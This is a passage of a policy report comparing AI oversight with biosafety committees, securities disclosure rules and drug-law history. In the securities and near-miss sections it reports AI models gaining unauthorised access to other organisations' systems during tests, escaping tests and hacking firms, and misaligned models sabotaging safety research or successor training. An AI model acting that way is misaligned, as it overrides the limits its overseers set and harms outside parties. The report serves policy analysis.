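The policy's critics include scientists who want stricter rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, said the policy could prove too permissive, too restrictive or anything in between, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

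Lipsitch's complaint is the more serious one, because the policy combines vague terms with heavy penalties. The policy replaces lists of agents with a judgement about risk so that it also covers unlisted pathogens. But it counts an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and a scientist who guesses wrong could lose five years of funding. A cautious scientist may change subjects instead. The pause that began in 2025 affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

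Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review groups. In September 2026, NIH was still pausing the affected projects until its own requirements were in place.

### NIH's plan to replace the Guidelines

NIH has also proposed replacing the Guidelines, which apply to recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA. Under them, a laboratory needs IBC approval to genetically modify tuberculosis bacteria so that they glow, but not to grow the natural bacteria. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), released on 19 August, would cover biomedical laboratory research with natural pathogens, toxins and prions, as well as genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. It would apply to institutions that receive any NIH funding and would extend to their privately funded work.

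Institutions currently register their committees with NIH. Under the draft, they would need NIH to approve a written assurance that they will comply, valid for up to four years, and covered research could not proceed without it. NIH would therefore approve institutions as well as the riskiest experiments. To save time, the draft would let one or a few committee members approve some low-risk work without a full meeting, which the current Guidelines don't allow.

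The draft would also make more information public by requiring institutions to post incident reports, including those too minor to send to NIH, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026). Institutions would have to notify NIH of some serious incidents within 24 hours, according to a summary by the research-training provider CITI Program. A new national centre would collect voluntary, confidential reports of near misses, which NIH would not use for enforcement if nobody caught an infection and nothing escaped. These reports might reveal problems that staff now keep quiet about, as they did at Texas A&M.

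The comment period closed on 19 October. NIH does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after publication.

### A review committee inside an AI developer

An AI developer could have a similar committee. Staff would submit a plan before starting a risky training run or giving a model a new kind of internal access. The committee could approve the plan, set conditions or refuse, and would report its decisions to a government agency. Some developers already have internal review groups. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews evidence about dangerous abilities and advises management, which makes the decision. An IBC has more power than this group, because researchers can't start the riskier kinds of experiment without its approval. It must also report serious problems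 to the government.

Review by experiment would suit AI in one important respect. A rule that covers only the main training run misses dangerous abilities that a developer adds later, but a committee can review each risky change whenever it comes. The tiers could carry over too:

- Routine bug fixes would be exempt.
- Using a model for a new task with its existing permissions would need only notice.
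- Letting a model write training code for its successor would need the committee's approval first.
- Letting a model run AI research with no human checking its changes would need an agency's approval as well.

Types of projects that the rules don't mention would wait until the agency decides on safeguards, as unforeseen experiments do under the NIH Guidelines.

AI safety researchers sometimes do their own version of gain-of-function work by deliberately creating a trait they fear. For example, they train a model, usually a small one, to deceive people so that they can study how to detect deception. A vague ban on making models more dangerous would stop some of this work, much as the American policy has caught studies of tuberculosis. A committee could instead ask how capable the model is, who can copy it and when the researchers will delete it.

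A large developer may run thousands of experiments in a week, so the committee would have to approve whole classes of work in advance and let single members handle minor cases, as the NIH draft would allow. It would also need someone to audit a sample of the projects that staff had declared exempt, as in the July policy.

Reviewers would be harder to keep independent at an AI company than at a university. Staff at AI companies commonly own shares or options whose value depends on the next model, so a strict version of the IBC conflict rule would disqualify most of them from reviewing it. Reviewers would also face more pressure, since a refusal at a university delays one scientist but could make an AI company lose its lead over a rival. Outsiders would probably need a majority of the votes, a fixed fee, full access to internal test results and the right to take a disagreement to the regulator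 without the company's permission. Published minutes could reveal trade secrets, so the regulator would get the full version and the public a redacted one.

Rules for AI would need a different legal basis, because leading AI developers depend on investment and sales, not research grants. The government could attach the same conditions to its contracts for AI services. Companies that wanted those contracts would have to comply, but they could give them up if compliance cost more than the contracts were worth. The conditions would not cover a company like Safe Superintelligence if it had no government contracts.

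A statute could bind every frontier developer regardless of its income, as the Cambridge ordinance bound laboratories regardless of their funding. It could require a developer to get a regulator's approval for its committee before doing any covered work, along the lines of the assurance NIH has proposed. The regulator would not have to judge thousands of experiments itself, and it could suspend its approval if the committee stopped doing its job.

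## Securities: telling investors what would matter to them

Securities law relies on disclosure and does not require approval of the business itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, cannot refuse a business plan the way a biosafety committee can refuse an experiment. A company may sell shares to the public in a venture that is reckless or almost certain to fail, as long as it discloses this. Several leading AI developers already have to follow securities law.

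### What a company files

Congress passed the two main securities laws after the 1929 crash. The Securities Act of 1933 applies when a company sells new shares to the public. The company must first file a registration statement. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, managers and risks. SEC staff can ask for changes, and the company can't complete any sales until the statement takes effect. The SEC can block a statement that is misleading or incomplete, but not one that accurately describes a dangerous business.

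Anthropic went through this process in 2026, submitting a confidential draft on 1 June, filing publicly on 26 October and listing its shares on Nasdaq in November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "approved or disapproved" the shares or vouched for the accuracy of the prospectus.

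The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires listed companies to keep disclosing information after the sale. They must file an annual report and three quarterly reports each year, as well as a current report, usually within four business days, after certain events such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of the chief executive.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, as Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* describes. Suppose a large company whose financial year ends in December discovers a problem on 2 July. It would normally cover the problem in a quarterly report due around 9 November. If it reported every six months, it could wait until its annual report, due around 1 March. An AI developer might finish, release and replace a model in that time.

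### What counts as material

Whether a company must disclose a fact often depends on whether the fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Put another way, the fact must significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* find it important, because that test would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivia. Courts now apply the same standard to decisions about buying and selling shares.

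Materiality is easy enough to judge for last year's profits, but harder for something that may never happen. Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was talking to Combustion Engineering, which agreed to buy it in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold before the announcement sued. In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

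Suppose a company worth $1 billion is discussing a takeover that would raise its value to $1.5 billion, and the talks have a 40% chance of success. The expected gain is 0.4 × $500 million = $200 million, or 20% of the company's value, so the talks are very probably material. The same company has a 90% chance of selling a warehouse at a profit of $1 million. The expected gain is $900,000, less than 0.1% of the company's value, so the sale is probably not material even though it is much more likely than the takeover.

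Courts don't require this calculation, and the Supreme Court set no percentage above which a fact becomes material. A judge or jury looks at all the circumstances, including how seriously the company's managers took the matter.

### When a company may stay silent

Many people believe that a listed company must publish every material fact as soon as it learns it. American securities law has no such general duty. A company can usually keep a material fact to itself until one of these things happens:

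- A registration statement or periodic report that must include the fact falls due.
- One of the events on the SEC's list for current reports occurs.
- The company says something that would be misleading without the fact.
- The company, or an insider who knows the fact, wants to trade its shares.
- The company tells selected outsiders, such as stock analysts, and so has to tell everyone.

The belief is closer to the truth in the European Union, where a listed company must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. The company can delay to protect a legitimate interest if it keeps the information secret and doesn't mislead anyone. Nasdaq also tells listed companies to publish material news promptly, but lets a company wait when publicity would harm its plans and it can keep the matter confidential. A developer with a secret model would probably argue that it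 meets both of Nasdaq's conditions.

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of Zicam, a nasal cold remedy. The company had received reports of users losing their sense of smell, but told investors to expect rapid growth in sales. It argued that the reports couldn't be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence and investors may do the same. An AI developer therefore can't assume that alarming incidents are immaterial just because there are few of them. But the Court also confirmed that the main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, doesn't require companies to disclose all material information, so a company can limit what it has to disclose by saying less.

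The Court went further in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a heavy type that was about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie's offering documents didn't discuss the limit. In 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because demand for the heavy oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

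An SEC rule called Item 303 requires companies to report known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income, as Katten's *Supreme Court Rejects Pure Omissions Liability Under Rule 10b-5* explains. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken this rule. The Supreme Court held that even if a company leaves out something Item 303 requires, investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission makes one of the company's statements misleading. The justices gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert, which is a half-truth, whereas saying nothing would not be.

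Item 303 still applies, and the SEC can enforce it. Investors can also sue under the 1933 Act if a registration statement omits a material fact that the rules require. An AI developer therefore has the strongest legal reason to be thorough when it is selling new shares. After the sale, investors have less power to sue over its silence, even about the same model.

### Four days to report a cyber incident

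In 2023, the SEC added material cyber incidents to the events that companies must disclose in a current report. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and material impact within four business days. Sivesind (2025) notes in *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures* that the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. A company that finds an intruder on Monday 7 December 2026 and decides on Thursday that the damage is material has until the following Wednesday to report it. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but a slow investigation can still postpone the report, as it can with the 15-day safety report for drugs.

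The company can also wait if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add another 30, and then a further 60 in extraordinary cases involving national security.

For an AI developer, the rule would cover a material theft of model weights but probably not a break-in by its model into someone else's servers. The SEC defines an incident by the danger to the reporting company's own systems or the information on them, so the victim might have to report such a break-in while the developer would not. This gap is serious because some of the worst known incidents with unreleased models were attacks on outsiders.

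In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind the rule or, failing that, to limit it to incidents that cause actual harm and material disruption. According to LexBlog, they argue that the rule leads to premature reports that help investors little. A thief may copy a model without disrupting anything, so the narrower rule might not cover one of the most dangerous thefts an AI company could suffer.

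The SEC does not appear to have changed the rule by early December 2026. It had planned to propose a broad revision of disclosure rules in October, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*. Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* listed cybersecurity as a possible topic. The disclosure proposal announced on 13 November dealt with executive pay (SEC, 2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins described the wider aim as disclosure "rooted in materiality", which would make the materiality test even more important.

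### Three facts about an unreleased model

Suppose an AI developer with listed shares is worth $500 billion and has a model that only its staff can use. The company knows three things about it:

| What the company knows | Chance that it gains or pays | Amount | Expected effect | Share of its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The model could support very profitable products. | 50% | $100 billion gain | $50 billion | 10% |
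| (b) A thief could use the model to attack water systems and do $40 billion of damage. | 0.05% | $40 billion loss | $20 million | 0.004% |
| (c) The model destroyed a bank's records during a test, and the bank is suing. | 50% | $60 billion loss | $30 billion | 6% |

The chance in (b) combines a 1% chance of the attack with a 5% chance that the victims could trace it to the developer and make the developer pay.

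The first fact is almost certainly material, but the company can still keep it secret for a while, because finishing a model isn't on the SEC's list of events that require a current report. In the meantime, the company can't deny having the model, and executives who know about it can't buy shares. When the next periodic report is due, the company may have to say that it expects revenue to rise, but it could probably do so without describing what the model can do.

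The lawsuit in (c) is also material. Under American accounting rules, a company must disclose a lawsuit in its financial statements if a material loss is reasonably possible, so this one would appear in the next quarterly report. If the bank doesn't know whose model destroyed its records, the company may not have to disclose the potential claim, because a company generally has to disclose a claim that nobody has made only if it thinks someone will probably make it. The company can therefore weaken its duty to disclose by hiding the incident well.

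The company may never have to report the danger to the water systems. The public's expected loss is 1% of $40 billion, or $400 million, which is twenty times the company's. But the materiality test is based on what matters to the company's investors, and $20 million is too small to matter to them when the company is worth $500 billion. The passage of time would not help either, although it does with (a) and (c). The company could file reports for years without mentioning the danger, provided it never said anything that made the omission misleading.

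Defenders of securities law could reply that a company involved in a disaster would lose customers and face new regulation even if it won every lawsuit. That's true, but the low probability of a disaster still reduces the expected loss. If the attack would cut the company's value by $100 billion, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $1 billion, or 0.2% of the company's value. A court isn't bound by this arithmetic and could still find such a large loss material. It could also find that reasonable investors care about more than money. But a company that wanted to keep quiet would have a respectable argument against both findings.

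Shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth. A catastrophe that cost the world $5 trillion would cost this company's shareholders at most $500 billion. The materiality test therefore underestimates the largest public harms the most.

### What AI developers have told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, took administrator access, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

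The prospectus also covers Anthropic's use of its own models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned about misaligned models, which behave in ways their developer did not intend. Such a model could undermine the coding and research it does for Anthropic, including safety research, or introduce flaws into later models. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Few other legal duties would have led a developer to publish all this in one document.

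Length is poor evidence of candour, however, because companies have an incentive to warn about everything. A warning helps to defend them if the danger comes true and investors say they didn't know. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. He also found that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it didn't.

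In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers AI's harms only as risks to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering harm to everyone else. Anthropic would be a natural first company because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. But the company warned investors that its public statements about AI risks could be used against it in lawsuits. A developer that volunteered a fact like (b) might therefore turn it into a liability like (c).

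Investors who dislike what they read also have little control over Anthropic. Its founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Other shareholders can sell, which may lower the share price, but they can't vote to stop a project.

SpaceX absorbed the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion, so xAI's work now falls under the same reporting duties. But a problem that would have been material to xAI alone may be too small to be material to a company as large as SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

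Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft have warned in annual reports since about 2018 that problems with AI could damage their reputations and create legal liability. Readers can't learn from such general warnings which models exist or what they can do. A $2 billion liability might ruin a small developer, but it would be a small share of Alphabet's annual revenue, which is hundreds of billions of dollars.

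A company that gives investors general warnings can still be sued if it hides a specific problem. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Alphabet, its parent company, didn't disclose the flaw and said in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. After the press revealed the problem, investors sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that they had plausibly claimed the reports were misleading, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. An AI developer that warns its models "could" escape their controls would face a similar claim if it already knew that one had, but only if investors found out and the escape was material to them.

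### Developers that stay private

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork with the SEC in June 2026 but does not appear to have published a prospectus by early December. According to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, the company said in June that it might "be a while" before it went public because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Investors valued it at $852 billion at the time, so even a very large developer can have no duty to publish an annual report. Safe Superintelligence is also private.

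A private company can't lie to its investors, because the antifraud rules cover private share sales too. But it can give them information in confidence, so the public may learn nothing. The 1934 Act requires regular public reports once a company has more than $10 million in assets and enough shareholders, generally 2,000. Employees who received their shares as pay mostly don't count, so even a large developer can stay under the limit by selling shares to a few wealthy funds.

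American companies and investment funds raised nearly $2.4 trillion privately in 2025 under the most common exemption from registration. A developer that wanted to keep its strongest model secret could fund years of training this way without filing a prospectus.

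## Whether disclosure rules need a disaster first

Congress didn't make companies publish a prospectus until after the crash of 1929, and it didn't make drug makers submit safety evidence before selling a new medicine until one had killed more than 100 people. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the drug law, scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. If they are right, legislatures will probably not make AI developers report their unreleased models until one of those models causes a disaster.

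Put exactly, the claim is that governments adopt mandatory pre-market disclosure only after visible harm, meaning deaths, injuries or losses that the public blames on the activity. People who say this may have any of three things in mind:

- **Necessity:** no such rule passes unless harm has come first.
- **Sufficiency:** once the harm is visible, a rule follows.
- **Content:** the harm determines what the rule requires.

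Harm might be necessary for a law but rarely enough to produce one. Or it might determine when a law passes, while the law's content comes from an earlier draft.

### The harms and the laws that followed

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance in its laboratory, then sent out 633 shipments. The mixture killed patients, including many children who had taken it for sore throats.

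Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the stock only because Massengill had labeled the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it. Inspectors and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six caused all the deaths. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 25 June 1938 then required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

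Under the 1938 rule, a manufacturer could start selling a drug if FDA did nothing for 60 days, according to the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. FDA's *Part II*, an official history, calls this pre-market approval, but it was a notification with a waiting period. FDA gained the power to approve drugs after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with defects, often with missing or shortened limbs.

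Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to clear thalidomide for the American market because the safety data were too thin. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, while she was asking for more data, the company seeking approval gave over 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients as an experiment. The FDA didn't know about the tablets. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 infants were later born with deformities in the United States. Under the amendments of 10 October 1962, companies had to get the agency's approval before selling a drug. From February 1963, they also had to send it their plans before testing a drug on people, a requirement that grew into the investigational new drug application (IND).

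On 2 June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for withholding bad results about giving the antidepressant Paxil to children. In one trial, children who took it had a higher risk of suicidal behaviour than those on a placebo. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) describes a 1998 company memo warning that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to admit that the drug had not been shown to work. The company settled for $2.5 million and set up its own trial register (Dyer, 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*). A federal register already existed, but the law behind it didn't require results to be reported and gave the government no way to make private companies comply, as the Institute of Medicine explained in *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012). The 2007 Act required results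 and introduced fines.

The first federal registration rule for pathogens followed a purchase. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland. At the time no federal law required people to register before sending or receiving such bacteria. Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud over his order and got 18 months' probation. In April 1996 Congress told the government to register laboratories that transferred dangerous agents. In autumn 2001 anthrax letters sickened 22 people, five of whom died, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. A law of 12 June 2002 extended the registration requirement to possessing dangerous agents, not just transferring them.

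The two securities cases involved financial losses. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell almost 90% from its peak in 1929 to its low in 1932. A House committee estimated that half of the $50 billion of new securities sold in the United States in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless. Federal law had not required sellers to tell buyers much about these securities. In Senate hearings in early 1933, the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora showed that National City Bank's securities arm had sold the public Peruvian bonds despite internal warnings about Peru's record of bad debts. The Securities Act followed in May 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act in June 1934.

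Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts in partnerships off its balance sheet, went bankrupt in December 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 made chief executives certify their companies' reports and required disclosure of such arrangements. It also called for faster reporting of important events, and two years later the SEC set a four-day deadline for most current reports.

### Rules that came before the harm

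Harris hadn't hurt anyone. Police seized the bacteria while they were still freeze-dried, and an Ohio health spokesman said the immediate threat was "probably minimal", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*. His case was a near miss that contributed to a federal registration law, but a disaster contributed too. The 1996 Act was a broad antiterrorism law that the CDC traces to the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. The bombing killed 168 people and didn't involve germs, but it led to a bill to which Congress could add a rule about them.

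The original clinical trial register is a clearer exception to the claim that disclosure rules need a disaster first. Congress required it in 1997, seven years before the Paxil lawsuit. *History, Policies, and Laws* lists people with serious diseases among the register's intended users. Patients wanted to find trials they could join. A disclosure rule can pass without a scandal if an organised group wants to use the information itself.

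Nuclear licensing also predates any accident at an American power reactor, since the country had no commercial power reactors when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown the harm nuclear weapons could do, but those were deliberate attacks, and the law that followed in 1946 was at least as much about keeping secrets as preventing harm. It gave the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. The 1954 Act relaxed that monopoly by letting private companies in under licence, so the industry had reason to welcome licensing. This makes nuclear energy a poor guide to AI, where companies start out free to build and licensing would restrict them.

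Biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research at Asilomar before anyone was known to have been harmed, but the resulting NIH Guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover everyone else, and none passed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did bind private laboratories, so disclosure rules don't always need a disaster first. But without visible harm, it is hard to get a national legislature to impose a new duty on private companies that are already doing the work and would rather not report it.

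Disasters can also lead regulators to tighten existing rules. In March 1979 a stuck valve and confused operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor had a construction permit and an operating licence. The next year the NRC began requiring plants to telephone it within an hour of a serious event, and made approved emergency plans a condition of operating. It already had the legal power to do this, so it didn't have to wait for Congress.

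### Harms that brought no rule

The claim that a disaster is enough to produce such rules is much weaker. Before the elixir, the FDA had assembled an exhibition of products that the old law allowed, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that killed people slowly. The FDA's commissioner also complained that another new drug, dinitrophenol, was still causing deaths and blindness in 1937. Even so, by the FDA's account, the bill to replace the old law languished in Congress for five years.

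In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon bought a strain of Salmonella from a medical supply company and put it in ten salad bars, sickening over 750 people, according to ASPR's *Biosecurity History*. No registration law followed for more than a decade, until the Harris case, which had no victims, helped to bring one about. This may be partly because investigators took more than a year to establish that the 1984 outbreak was deliberate, by which time it was old news, and partly because plague sent by mail sounds far worse than food poisoning.

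People remember the disasters that led to laws and forget the others, which makes the link between disasters and laws look stronger than it is. Suppose drug scandals happen at random, once every three years on average, and have no influence on Congress. A drug law passed on any given day would still have about an 81% chance of coming within five years after a scandal (1 − e^(−5/3)). A historian looking back from the law would therefore usually find a recent scandal that seemed to explain it.

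It is more informative to take a proposal that already existed and see what happened to it when the harm arrived.

| Law | What already existed | Event | Time from event to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, 1933 | Failed federal bills from the years after the First World War | Stock market crash, October 1929 | 3 years 7 months |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | A bill introduced in 1933 | Reports of elixir deaths, October 1937 | 8 months |
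| Drug amendments, 1962 | A Senate bill mainly about drug prices and marketing | Newspaper story about thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | 87 days |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | A bill that a Senate committee had just approved | WorldCom, a telecoms company, admits a $3.8 billion misstatement, 25 June 2002 | 35 days |
| Bioterrorism Act, 2002 | A proposal from the Clinton administration, May 1999 | Anthrax letters, October 2001 | 8 months |
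| FDA Amendments Act, 2007 | Calls for a general trial register since 1977 | Paxil lawsuit, June 2004 | More than 3 years |

The two laws that passed fastest were already moving through Congress as bills. The 1962 bill was revived by Morton Mintz's Washington Post story about an American tragedy that Kelsey had prevented. Senator Estes Kefauver had alerted the press to thalidomide because his bill was losing momentum, as Tantibanchachai notes. Britain had far more victims but no bill close to passing, and its reform, the Medicines Act of 1968, took effect only in 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. How quickly a law passes evidently depends less on the severity of the harm than on whether a politician has a bill ready.

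The slow cases fit this too. After the crash, Congress passed no securities law until a new president had taken office and Pecora's hearings had begun. Congress passed the Paxil provisions as part of a bill that renewed the fees drug companies pay the FDA. Without the renewal, the agency would have lost a significant amount of money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)*, so Congress had to pass something by the end of September 2007 anyway.

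None of this proves that the harm caused any particular law. Ballentine acknowledges that the parties had settled most of their arguments over the drug bill by 1937. It might have passed within a year or two without the elixir, which most clearly changed the bill's text.

### How far the harm writes the rule

Before the elixir deaths, the pending bill mostly covered labels, false claims and factory inspections. Legislators added the section on new drugs afterwards, to prevent another such case. The rule closely matches the harm, since the company hadn't tested a new product for safety and companies now had to. Congress likewise regulated pathogen transfers in 1996 because Harris had ordered his bacteria from a supplier.

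That close fit was also the 1996 law's main weakness. At a hearing in May 1999, recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999), the committee's chairman pointed out that a convicted criminal could legally keep anthrax in a garage. Anyone who had acquired an agent before April 1997, or grown it from a natural source, did not have to register. Only about 120 facilities had registered. Fred Upton, who chaired the session, said that policy in this area had been one of "reaction to bad events, rather than pro-active thinking", and that waiting for an attack would be short-sighted. Congress had still not acted when an attack came two years later.

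There were respectable reasons for the delay. Bart Stupak, the senior Democrat at the hearing, worried that laboratories would abandon research on these diseases if the rules became too burdensome. He also said the CDC plainly didn't want to police the scientists it worked with. But by the end of 2003, after the possession rule took effect, 431 organisations had registered with the CDC, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2023). Some of them probably started this work only after the letters, when research funding rose sharply. Even so, the old rule had very likely missed many laboratories.

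The anthrax letters got the 2002 law passed, but its content came from the 1999 hearing, where the concern was a different kind of culprit. The gap it closed wasn't obviously the one the letters exposed. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, though he died before the case could go to trial. If the FBI was right, the government would have learned from registering possession only that its own laboratory held anthrax.

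The law passed after thalidomide was a similar mixture. Kefauver had begun his hearings over drug prices, and his bill lacked support. Congress then removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, as *Orphans in the Market* describes, and added provisions, drafted by the FDA, aimed at preventing another thalidomide. The duty to file trial plans was a response to the 20,000 patients the agency hadn't known about. But the best-known change required companies to prove that a drug worked, and thalidomide, though it caused birth defects, was an effective sedative.

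*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* goes further, dismissing the 1938 and 1962 laws as "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that entrenched animal testing. It points out that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. This is a fair warning against choosing tests in a hurry, but a less convincing argument against the laws. Some rabbits do develop the defects, and the duty to report trials would have been useful whatever the animal tests showed.

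The claim that disasters determine what disclosure rules contain is about half right. Harm reliably changes which parts of a bill legislators care about, and sometimes leads them to add a new part. Much of the rest comes from proposals that existed before the harm occurred.

### Near misses with AI models

The AI break-ins of 2026, such as the Hugging Face hack, did some damage but were near misses compared with the elixir or the anthrax letters. By then the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that require some disclosure from frontier developers, so the claim that disclosure rules need a disaster first is false for AI, at least for modest duties. The weaker version of the claim still looks right at the federal level. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law requiring disclosure before release, even though the incidents were public and at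 least one leading developer was asking for stronger regulation.

Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, argues for acting before a disaster. She credits the 1937 scandal with turning science into policy, but she also thinks regulators became too strict about nuclear energy after accidents such as Chernobyl. On this view, waiting for a disaster means that people die, and the rule that follows may also be worse.

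Near misses can prompt new rules without a disaster, but not reliably. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same type of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, and similarly misled the operators, who caught the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it still hadn't done so when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island. Unlike the Davis-Besse incident, the Harris case was simple enough for anyone to understand from a headline, and it came when Congress was about to pass a terrorism bill.

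The AI break-ins are somewhere in between. A newspaper reader can grasp that a model escaped its test and hacked a company. But if a model nearly corrupts the training of its successor and an engineer stops it in time, that is a near miss like Davis-Besse. Outsiders won't hear of it unless the developer tells them, and no rule requires developers to do so.

If a near miss does lead to a federal law, the 1996 precedent suggests that the law will be narrow. Legislators reacting to the break-ins would naturally require secure test environments and prompt reports of escapes. They might well leave out a model that never escapes and that its owner quietly uses for AI research, just as the 1996 law left out anthrax that nobody had mailed. A rule copied from the last incident also can't account for harms that have never occurred and that nobody has yet imagined. Carpenter (2024) argues in *Approval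 Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI regulators would have to consider such harms, whereas drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong because medicine has spent a century or more cataloguing it.

A broader rule may have its best chance if someone drafts it before the next incident. In 1938, 1962 and 2002, Congress had only weeks or months to act while the public was angry, and it mostly used proposals that already existed. A bill that already covered internal deployment would have a fair chance of passing in such a period. Without one, a drafter in a hurry would probably start from whatever had just gone wrong.

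## What AI law requires before a model is released

A legislator who wanted to cover internal deployment could build on laws in California, New York and Illinois that already mention it. These laws require reports but not permission. The European Union (EU) also requires reports on the largest models, though it is unclear whether this includes models that are never released outside the company. The US government has a voluntary scheme, and in June 2026 it also used export controls to force two models off the market for 18 days.

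### The American reporting order of 2023

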